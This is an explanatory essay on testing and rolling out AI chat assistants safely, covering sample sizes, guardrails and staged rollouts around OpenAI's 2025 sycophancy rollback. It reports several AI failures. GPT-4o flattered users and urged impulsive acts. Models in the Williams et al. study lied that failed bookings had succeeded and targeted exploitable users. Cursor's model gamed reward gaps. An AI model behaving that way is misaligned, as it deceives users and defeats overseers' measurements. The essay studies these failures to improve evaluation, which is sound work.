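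Both accounts trace the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

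According to the newspaper investigation, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

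The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. The remedy depends on what happened, because a company that missed a warning needs better tests, while one that launched despite a warning needs to change how it makes decisions. The accounts agree that OpenAI weighed its experts' doubts against good metrics and chose to follow the metrics.

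According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later reported more serious faults than flattery, saying the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick patch, and on Monday, April 28, started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

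OpenAI said the rollback gave users an earlier version with more balanced responses. The newspaper investigation identifies that version as GG, released in late March, and reports that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written that the last couple of updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, but acknowledges that such edits do less than training.

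GG illustrates a weakness of any test that compares a candidate only with the current version. If the current version already flatters people, a candidate that flatters them equally will score no worse. The maker therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and individual cases can't establish how often a chatbot causes a crisis. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had no count of such cases to compare with the ratings.

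### How an A/B test selects for retention

Retention is the share of users who come back. A company that uses it to approve changes follows a simple algorithm:

1. Start with the current version.
2. Make a change, and give the changed version to a random group of users.
3. If retention is higher in that group than in the control group, keep the change. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with the next change.

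If *m* is the current version, *m′* the changed one and *R* the measured retention, the rule is

next version = *m′* if *R*(*m′*) > *R*(*m*), otherwise *m*

The rule doesn't consider why retention rose. People return to an assistant that solves their problems, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson defended the metric. They may also return because it agrees with them, ends every answer with an invitation to continue, or hides its uncertainty so that they don't check elsewhere. Making a model more helpful is hard and making it more agreeable is easier, so after many rounds a team could end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody had proposed flattery.

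This kind of selection is weak, however, because each test provides little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and picking the best of five candidates carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A training run, by contrast, can draw on reactions to millions of replies. A company that ships a few major updates a year could hardly produce an elaborately manipulative model through A/B tests alone.

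Testing is more likely to miss a flaw from training when both reward the same thing. OpenAI trained its April candidate models partly on users' ratings, then chose among them partly by users' preferences in A/B tests. If users reward flattery in both, the tests will favour the more flattering model instead of exposing the flaw.

### Training a model on users' reactions

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this danger in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They then trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, collected new conversations, and trained it again.

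In one setting, simulated users talked about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, it began to encourage them. In another, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the failure. The trained model often told them the booking had succeeded, because honestly reporting the error got lower ratings.

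The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting easy to exploit, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to use details in the conversation to tell the groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and treated everyone else properly. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Attempts to fix the problem often worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

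Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their models were also small by today's standards. The experiments show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but a company can't use them to estimate how many of its customers give such feedback.

Meta has since published evidence from real users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how people would react to the company's social chatbots, for example with a thumbs-up. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor came to favour flattery. The researchers compare this with ChatGPT's problem with flattery. They used the predictions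 only to help select training examples and did not reward the chatbot directly for predicted reactions.

The first of these findings gives the maker a reason to be cautious about ratings. If people seldom give questions a thumbs-up, the milder default could score worse for asking about the sister's reasons.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains on live use much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards, retrains its coding model, checks it for regressions with offline evaluations, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

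During training, the model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model therefore was not penalized for invalid calls, and it began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

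Meta's predictor undervalued clarifying questions, and Cursor's reward overvalued them. In neither case did the score depend on whether the user needed the question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users keep such a system from gaming its metrics, because people with work to finish are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, and each exploit becomes a bug report. That is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs. But when an AI tells a man that his sister is in the wrong, no error message shows him whether the answer was bad. Frequent releases also make slow effects hard to study. With a new version every five hours, a 14-day test would span about 67 versions.

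### A main metric close to the user's benefit

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collected and used feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than whether users return the next day, but users can still be satisfied with something that doesn't benefit them. The most useful metrics record whether users got the help they wanted. A coding company can check whether users keep an edit, and a developer can check whether answers to factual questions were right.

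Even that second check is imperfect. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check answers to prompts typical of real use for factual errors. When humans judged the same claims, they agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the model had usually caught errors the humans missed.

No comparable check exists for a family quarrel. The maker could ask people two weeks later whether the conversation had helped them, but few would reply, and those who did might differ from the rest. Instead it measures the share of people who answer the question about the other side's reasons. This shows whether the man considers his sister's position, which the new default is meant to encourage. But he could answer the question and still get poor advice, and the metric doesn't measure what happens to her.

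The maker should name one main metric before the test starts. Suppose a change has no effect at all and the team checks 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A team free to choose its favourite afterwards will usually find something to celebrate.

The definition of a metric also needs care, as Meta's two measures of engagement show. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged with the chatbot. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all:

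depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

Suppose five people in the control arm send 20 messages each and another five send four each, for a depth of 12 messages per active user. If a new version drives away the light users and changes nothing for the others, depth rises to 20, although nobody sends more messages. Random assignment no longer keeps the groups comparable, because the version affects who gets counted. A company that looked only at depth would see an improvement despite losing half its active users. Nie and colleagues report both depth and breadth, and breadth would fall in this example.

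### Guardrails for sycophancy and distress

A guardrail metric for sycophancy should be based on the assistant's replies rather than users' reactions, because users can respond well to flattery. OpenAI published such a measurement with GPT-5 in August 2025. In an offline test, it gave models a fixed set of messages likely to provoke bad replies and scored the replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI then checked a random sample of the fast model's real replies in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

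The offline figure fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, and the live figures show a similar fall. That agreement is encouraging because the two methods used different conversations. But the live figures are preliminary, and OpenAI gave only relative changes. A 75% fall could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%.

OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may improve its score by avoiding the forms of flattery that the score detects while keeping others. Some of the evidence should therefore come from a measurement that was not used in training.

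Meta's twelfth model shows why a second measurement is useful. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people would find more engaging, scored the new version higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and now treat a gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. The A/B test showed that the reward model was a poor proxy for engagement, but it could not have shown whether engagement was a poor proxy for people's welfare. The paper also tracks response characteristics over time, including emojis, preachiness and false refusals, but not sycophancy.

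Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Imagine that the assistant endorses accusations too early in 4% of quarrels, and that a new version does so every time for the most suggestible 2% of users but behaves as before with everyone else. The overall rate rises only to

0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 5.9%

For the 2%, however, it has risen from 4% to 100%. The maker should measure the guardrail separately for each type of conversation, and have reviewers read the worst replies as well as a random sample.

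Signs of distress are rarer still. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, the maker's treatment arm of 50,000 would include 35 such people. Almost nothing that happened to them would noticeably change an average, and 35 people are too few to demonstrate that a change is safe for this group.

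Most of the evidence on distress must therefore come from constructed tests and clinicians. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and says the update reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It also published new tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania, which it built around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Such tests are good for comparing two versions, but a developer needs samples of real conversations to learn how often the failures occur.

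### The reversal of automatic routing

Guardrails work only if a company respects them when the main business metric falls. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

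On December 11, OpenAI ended automatic routing for free and Go users. The Decoder linked the change to slow answers and falling daily use, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives a different motive in its title. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, because the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, was both the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The evidence also doesn't connect the decision to Turley's memo.

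The slower models were measurably more accurate when the router was introduced. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5's reasoning model without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, while the fast model answered 46% correctly and 47% wrongly. These figures come from August, and the gap may have been different for GPT-5.2. A measure of daily use leaves out this difference in accuracy, because a user notices a long wait immediately but may never learn that a quick answer was wrong, and so has no reason to stay away.

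There is also a good case for the reversal. Someone who gives up waiting gets no answer, and many questions don't need a reasoning model. Earlier in the year, as The Decoder reported, some users had called the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that it sent expensive requests to cheaper models. In its defence, OpenAI cited safety tests on subjects including mental health and emotional reliance, and GPT-5.2 Instant did at least as well as the reasoning models on most of the tests.

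A better test of the router would take only the questions it selected for the reasoning model and randomly assign each one to either that model or the fast one. The company could then compare how often people got a correct answer from each model before they gave up. This measure would account for both speed and accuracy.

### Experts who can stop a release

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. This addresses the launch decision that went wrong in April. The promise will do little, though, if managers can still use good test results to overrule an expert's doubts.

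A few procedural rules can give the maker's reviewers real power. Reviewers should read conversations from both versions without knowing which is which, and record their objections before seeing the ratings. An objection should quote the replies that caused it, because "it feels off" is hard to weigh against a percentage. If a reviewer objects, the release stops until the team fixes the fault or a named executive overrules the objection in writing.

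Experts can also misjudge a change because they know the product too well, and they may dislike a tone that ordinary users find kind. Their right to block a release therefore works best when using it leads to more investigation, such as a new offline test for the suspected fault. In April, OpenAI might have found out whether its testers were right by running a few hundred constructed prompts about bad business ideas.

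### Holdouts for slow effects

Some effects take longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does mean that high usage is poor evidence that people are doing well.

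A holdout helps because chance decides who stays on the old version. The maker could keep a random 1% of users on the old default for three months after launch, tell them it has done so, and let them switch. It should compare everyone originally assigned to each version, including people who have since switched or left the service, or it will repeat the error in the "depth" example. Each month it could measure how often the assistant endorses accusations too early and how often people return with the same quarrel, and survey users briefly.

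Early reactions can also mislead in the other direction. VentureBeat reported that a week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI made the old model available again to all paying users by default. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as the most popular choice by then. Some people had probably adjusted. But GPT-5.2 was also the newest flagship, and people tend to stay with what a product offers them first, so its popularity doesn't prove that they preferred it. By keeping a random group of users on GPT-4o, OpenAI could have distinguished a lasting preference for it from a temporary reaction to the change.

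### Three verdicts on one test

Suppose the maker has run its milder default for 14 days, and every difference below is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The figures cover only conversations about personal quarrels.

| Measure | Old default | Milder default | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated replies that got a thumbs-up | 62% | 68% | +6 |
| People who came back within a week | 70% | 72% | +2 |
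| People who answered the question about the other side's reasons (main metric) | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Conversations in which the assistant endorsed no accusation before hearing those reasons (guardrail) | 96% | 93% | −3 |

Three reasonable-sounding decision rules lead to three different verdicts.

| Decision rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release if ratings and return both rise | +6 and +2 | Release to everyone |
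| Add the three gains and subtract twice the guardrail loss. Release at 6 or more, withdraw below 0, otherwise hold | 6 + 2 + 3 − (2 × 3) = 5 | Hold at the present share of users |
| Release only if the main metric rises and the guardrail does not fall | +3, but −3 | Withdraw |

The first rule would repeat OpenAI's decision of April 2025. The second rule's result depends on a weight that somebody chose, although the rule looks more balanced. The score is 8 if the guardrail loss counts once, so the maker releases the change, but −1 if the loss counts four times, so the maker withdraws it. A team under pressure to raise daily use can easily find a reason to choose the smaller weight.

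Before the test, the maker committed to the third rule by writing that the assistant must endorse accusations no more often than the current version does. Premature endorsements have risen from 4% to 7% of these conversations. If one in ten of the maker's 10 million weekly users brings one quarrel to the assistant each week, a full release would produce about 30,000 more premature endorsements a week.

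After withdrawing this version, the maker can keep working on the idea, since more people did consider the other side. Reviewers might find that the assistant acknowledges the hurt and asks for the sister's reasons, as intended, but gives in when the man replies, "So you agree with me." The maker could add an instruction for handling that reply, replay stored conversations to check the assistant's first response, and use constructed ones to check how it responds when a user insists. Everyone stays on the old default until the guardrail recovers.

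## Choosing how many people to expose, and how fast

In the maker's 14-day test, premature endorsements rose from 4% to 7% of conversations about quarrels. Fewer than 700 conversations in each arm would usually be enough to detect a rise that large. Mental health crises are far rarer, and detecting a change in their rate can take hundreds of thousands of people in each arm.

### The sample-size rule

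Analysts often decide the size of an A/B test with a rule of thumb:

*n* = 16 × σ² / δ²

Here *n* is the number of people in each arm, σ² is the variance, which measures how much the outcome differs from one person to the next, and δ is the smallest difference between the arms that the developer wants to be able to detect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Because the rule divides by δ², halving δ quadruples the number of people needed.

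The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, the full expression given in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a change with no effect will still produce a "significant" result 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The 2 is there because both arms contribute noise, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains.

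These settings are better suited to finding improvements than to finding harm. With 80% power, a developer will miss one in five harmful changes of exactly the size it wanted to catch. To miss only one in twenty, it must replace the 16 in the sample-size formula with 26.

### A harm that affects 0.07% of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the original source of the estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change this figure a lot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Neither it nor Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) gives a newer rate.

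Suppose the maker's users resemble ChatGPT's, and it wants to detect a 20% relative rise, from 0.07% to 0.084%. The difference is 0.00014, so each arm needs

16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 571,000 people

In an ordinary week, about 400 people in an arm of that size would show such signs. If the new default raises the rate by a fifth, about 80 more people in the treatment arm will show them.

Making the harm rarer doesn't reduce that number. If *r* is the relative rise, the extra cases in the treatment arm are

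*n* × *r* × *p* ≈ 16 / *r*

The number of extra cases needed to detect a rise in harm does not depend on the harm's usual rate, *p*. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 80 extra cases whether the harm affects seven users in ten thousand or seven in a million, although the cases are spread over more people when the harm is rarer. Detecting a 10% rise takes about 160. No company should run the test if each case is a death.

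With the 50,000 people per arm in its original plan, the maker could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 68%, from 35 people to 59. That figure is optimistic because the variance increases with the rate. Using the average of the two rates for *p* raises it to about 80%.

The new default also affects only people who bring a quarrel to the assistant, about a tenth of the maker's users in a given week. To get 571,000 of them in each arm, the maker would have to assign 5.7 million users to each, but it has only 10 million users in total.

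Errors in detection make the problem worse. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If half the people the software counts are false positives, and that number stays the same, a 20% rise in real cases will look like a 10% rise. The maker would need four times as many people to detect it.

A company can expose fewer people by using a much larger control arm. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives a power formula in which the noise depends on 1/*n*ₜ + 1/*n*꜀, where *n*ₜ and *n*꜀ are the sizes of the treatment and control arms. An even split is best when the total is fixed, but people in the control arm don't get the risky version. Ignoring the complication about quarrels, the maker could detect the 20% rise by giving the new default to about 294,000 people and comparing them with all its other users. The expected number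 of extra cases would fall from 80 to about 41, but the maker would have to scan the conversations of all 10 million users for signs of mental illness.

### When a test finds no cases

Now suppose the maker looks for something rarer still, such as a user who attacks a relative after the assistant has endorsed his anger, and finds no cases among 50,000 people. If the true risk per person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three, an approximate upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence:

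*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 50,000 people, the limit is 6 in 100,000, so a test that finds no cases is still compatible with 600 cases among the maker's 10 million users. The rule also assumes that the maker would notice every case. If it would notice only half, the 600 becomes 1,200. To rule out more than ten cases among the 10 million, the maker would have to test 3 million people and find no cases, even with perfect detection.

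Testing a change on a small group limits how many people it can harm, but the maker can detect rare harms only by exposing many people to the change.

Offline tests of the assistant's replies partly avoid this problem, because they need far fewer cases. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. By the sample-size rule, about 115 independent responses from each model would be enough to detect that 13-point gap. The percentages are OpenAI's own, and better replies in a simulation don't prove that people fare better. But if a model fails such a test, the company has good reason to stop before putting any user at risk.

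### A ramp from 1% to everyone

Engineers call the series of widening stages a ramp. The table shows a ramp for the maker's milder default, on three assumptions: the maker has fixed the fault that led it to withdraw the earlier version, one user in ten brings a quarrel to the assistant each week, and over one week analysts compare users on the new default with an equally large group on the old one. All the detectable rises are calculated with the simple rule, which is least reliable in the first row because the expected number of cases there is so small.

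| Share of users with the new default | People among them with a quarrel | Smallest detectable rise in premature endorsements, from 4% | Smallest detectable rise in people with signs of psychosis or mania | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.8 points | 7 to 18 | One week |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.4 points | 35 to 59 | One week |
| 25% | 250,000 | 0.2 points | 175 to 228 | One week |
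| 50% | 500,000 | 0.1 points | 350 to 425 | Two weeks |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | No comparison without a holdout | No comparison without a holdout | Three months with a 1% holdout |

The first stage is large enough to detect the three-point rise that made the maker withdraw its earlier version. The later stages add little to what the maker knows about the assistant's replies. The maker learns more from them about what happens to people, but one week of data is not enough at any stage to detect a 20% rise in signs of psychosis or mania.

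Each stage should last at least a week because people use the assistant differently at weekends and because early results overrepresent its heaviest users. Someone who opens it every day enters the test on the first day, while someone who opens it once a week may not enter until the seventh. Xu and colleagues give this bias as a reason to keep LinkedIn's experiments at 50% for at least a week. With a chat assistant, the first people exposed are also the heaviest users, who had the worst average outcomes in OpenAI's study with MIT.

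LinkedIn moves faster in the early stages. Its software considers widening a release every day, using the formula

risk = size of relative change × share of users affected × share who get the new version

The release can proceed if the risk is below a limit set for that metric. A rise in premature endorsements from 4% to 7% is a relative change of 75%. If it affects a tenth of users, the risk is about 0.4% when 5% of users get the new version and 1.9% when 25% do. With a limit of 1%, the software would allow the first step but not the second. Xu and colleagues set minimum values for the share of users affected and the share given the new version, so that a very bad change can't pass just because it reaches few people. But the formula still allows a small group to get much worse advice, which the maker's guardrail forbids.

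Two of LinkedIn's other settings would be wrong for the maker. The software accepts up to a 20% chance of approving a step that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If it hasn't reached a verdict after seven days, it recommends going ahead. Xu and colleagues justify the high tolerance for risk by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. The maker can't identify slow harms quickly, so it should hold the release when the evidence is unclear.

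The researchers replayed their method on 484 past experiments. It stopped 29% of them before they reached half of users, and nearly half of those stops came at the 25% stage. It would have reached the 50% stage in about half the time staff took. After one day at 5%, it recommended widening 58% of the experiments, and a full week of data would have led to the same recommendation for all of them. This is good evidence that the method is consistent over a week, but not evidence about effects that appear a month later.

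Xu and colleagues also argue that a slow ramp can do more damage than a fast one. In their example, a change cuts revenue by 1%, a loss too small to detect in a test on 10% of users, even after two weeks. That much exposure is equivalent to 1.4 days of use by everyone. A test on half the users could detect the loss in two days, which is equivalent to one day of use by everyone.

That calculation is sound for lost revenue, which accumulates evenly. It works less well for harm to people, because a single bad conversation may damage a relationship. The faster test involves fewer days of use, but it gives the new version to five times as many people.

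### Looking at the results early

A team that checks its results every morning and acts on the first significant difference will get far more false alarms than the 5% it planned for. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 8% after two looks, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred, when analysts test accumulating data at the 5% level each time. Ten unrelated tests would give a 40% chance, but the risk rises more slowly with ten looks at one experiment because they share much of their data. It still keeps rising, and a team that never stopped looking would eventually get a false alarm.

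A false alarm about harm delays a good change, and engineers who keep searching for faults that don't exist stop trusting the alarm. A false sign of benefit can lead a company to launch a change that does nothing.

If a team knows in advance when it will look at its results, it can set a stricter threshold for each look. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes two ways to do this. Pocock's uses the same threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires much stronger evidence at the early looks. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* gives the plan for a kidney treatment trial that used O'Brien and Fleming's method. The trial set thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three looks, which kept the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The correction raised the required number of patients only from 546 to 560.

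Engineers watching for a crash can't wait for a scheduled check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a test that Netflix can check after every observation. The software calculates a band around each version's results that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution throughout the test. An ordinary 95% band is reliable only at one moment chosen in advance. With the sequential bands, engineers can stop as soon as the two versions' bands separate, however often they have checked.

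The drawback is a wider band. According to the paper's formulas, after 10,000 observations of one version the band extends about 2.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary band. Detecting small differences therefore takes roughly four times as much data.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments comparing two identical versions, and checked for a difference after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary statistical tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of them, and the sequential test gave none. In real releases at Netflix, the sequential test detected a delay in starting videos after about 65 seconds and a bug that stopped some videos from playing after about 11 seconds. The company's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

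The test has two other features that would be useful to a chat company. It compares whole distributions, so it can detect a version that makes the slowest videos slower without changing the average. Engineers can also end the test without an alarm once the data show that any difference is smaller than a limit they set beforehand. Without such a rule, a team may treat a lack of data as evidence that the change is safe.

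Adjusting the results for what a company already knows about its users can shorten these tests. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that such adjustment clearly reduced the time needed in a test of streaming software.

None of these methods solves the problem of rare harms. Netflix gets so many play requests that it collects plenty of data in 11 seconds, while the maker's treatment arm would include only about 35 people in distress. Lindon and colleagues also warn that when events are rare and tests run for a long time, usage patterns are likely to change and break one of their method's assumptions. The maker should therefore use a sequential test for errors and flagged replies, and check its main metric at a few planned points.

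### Checking the assignment

Before reading any result, analysts should count the people in each arm. Suppose the maker gave each of 100,000 people an equal chance of either arm, but logged 50,600 in the control arm and 49,400 in the treatment arm. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tests. Engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually means the assignment or the logging is faulty. For example, the new version may crash on older phones before the software logs the user.

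The gap of 1,200 people is more than 30 times the number of people the maker expects to be in distress in each arm, which is 35. If the missing users had the worst experiences, the new default will look better than it is. The maker should disregard the comparison until it has found the cause of the gap.

The team can also test its procedure by giving both arms the same version. About 5% of its metrics should then show a significant difference, and if many more do, there is an error in the software or the statistics. Analysts should check that users in the two arms behaved alike in the week before the test. They should also log which version produced each reply, because a router might send someone in the treatment arm to the old model.

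### Running several tests at once

A large company can't run its tests one at a time. Using a different salt to randomise users in each test keeps each comparison fair on average, but two changes that are harmless on their own may still harm users who get both.

Suppose the maker tests its milder default on 5% of users while another team gives a different 5% a longer memory of past conversations, with each group drawn independently. Only 0.25% of users, or 25,000 people, get both changes, and about 2,500 of them talk to the assistant about a quarrel that week. For one of them, the assistant might use his old complaints about his sister as evidence against her. Both teams could report good results and launch, and everyone would then get a combination that had hardly been tested. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 apparently caused a similar problem when combined.

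Tests that affect the same behaviour should use separate groups of users, and the company should test the combination before launching both changes. Separate groups leave fewer people for each test. If only 20% of users are available, an even split puts at most 10% in each arm. Measuring whether one change alters the effect of another takes about four times as many people as measuring an effect of the same size from a single change.

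### Who goes first

Staff and informed volunteers should get a risky change first. Neither group is representative of users as a whole, so the company still has to decide which ordinary users should get it next.

Free users are a convenient group to start with because there are usually many of them, and a fault that drives them away costs little revenue. But if paying customers get only versions already tested on free users, the free users bear the risk of making the product safer for paying customers. Starting with paying users puts the risk on people who may depend on the product for work and so have more to lose if it gets worse. Businesses often receive changes last, as they did when Anthropic released auto mode, because administrators need time to review a change and a fault can affect the firm's own customers.

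Results from one group of users may not hold for the next. Free users might ask the assistant about family quarrels more often, while business users might ask more about spreadsheets, so a default could pass its test on one plan and fail on another.

After staff and volunteers, the fairest group to receive a low-risk change is a random sample of users from all the plans that will eventually get it. Everyone on those plans then has the same chance of going first, and the results describe the whole user base. Using a new hash salt to pick the sample for each release also keeps the same users from going first every time. If 50 releases a year each start with a random 1% of users, about 40% of users will be in at least one first stage in a year.

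### Whether a company can exclude minors and people in distress

An equal chance of selection doesn't mean equal risk, because some people are more easily harmed. A company that already identifies users as minors can exclude them from a test without much difficulty. OpenAI, for example, began rolling out a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, it switches on automatically when a user's age information, or an estimate of their age, puts them under 18.

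Age estimates will still miss some minors. If 5% of the maker's users were under 18 and its software recognised nine in ten of them, an arm of 50,000 would include about 250. The company should also check that its safeguards work. When the non-profit Common Sense Media tried OpenAI's teen version with test accounts, it found that alerts to parents about dangerous conversations often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The dispute is about alerts and doesn't show how accurate the age estimates are.

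Identifying people in distress is harder because there are so few of them. Suppose software recognises 80% of the 35 people in the treatment arm who show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will correctly flag 28 people, miss seven and wrongly flag about 500. About 95% of the flags would be wrong, which is too many for a diagnosis but good enough for excluding people from a test, because the maker loses only about 1% of its sample.

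Some vulnerable people show no signs until the test has begun, so the software can't exclude them beforehand. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were first episodes. A screen based on a previous diagnosis of psychosis would probably have missed most of these patients, though one centre's cases may not be typical. The vulnerable group may also be large. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. In a test arm of 50,000, that would be 2,500 to 7,500 people, most of whom the maker couldn't identify.

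The maker can exclude people it recognises beforehand as vulnerable, as long as it applies the same screen to both arms. If someone in the treatment arm later shows signs of distress, the software should return them to the old default. Analysts should still count that person in the treatment arm, because otherwise they will remove the cases they are looking for.

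## Finding effects that users cannot see

The sister in the invented case has never used the assistant, so she can't rate its replies or press the button that keeps the old version, and she is in neither arm of the test. The maker could get consent, guardrails and sample size right and still learn nothing about how the new default affects her.

### What ratings, complaints and consent leave out

A user sees only her own conversation, so she doesn't know whether the assistant gives other people better advice or lower prices. Shoppers who suspected unequal prices had to pool what each of them had seen. A user also can't see what a change does to people outside the conversation, such as a relative who receives an angry message that the assistant drafted. Some effects exist only across a population. If an assistant gives the same opening sentence to 10,000 job applicants, each may be pleased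 with it, and only employers will notice the repetition.

A rating records what one person thought of one reply. Only someone who knows she was harmed, and by what, can complain about it. The sister may notice that her brother has stopped calling, but she has no reason to suspect a chat assistant. Individual consent doesn't solve this problem either, because her brother can accept a risk to himself but not a risk to her.

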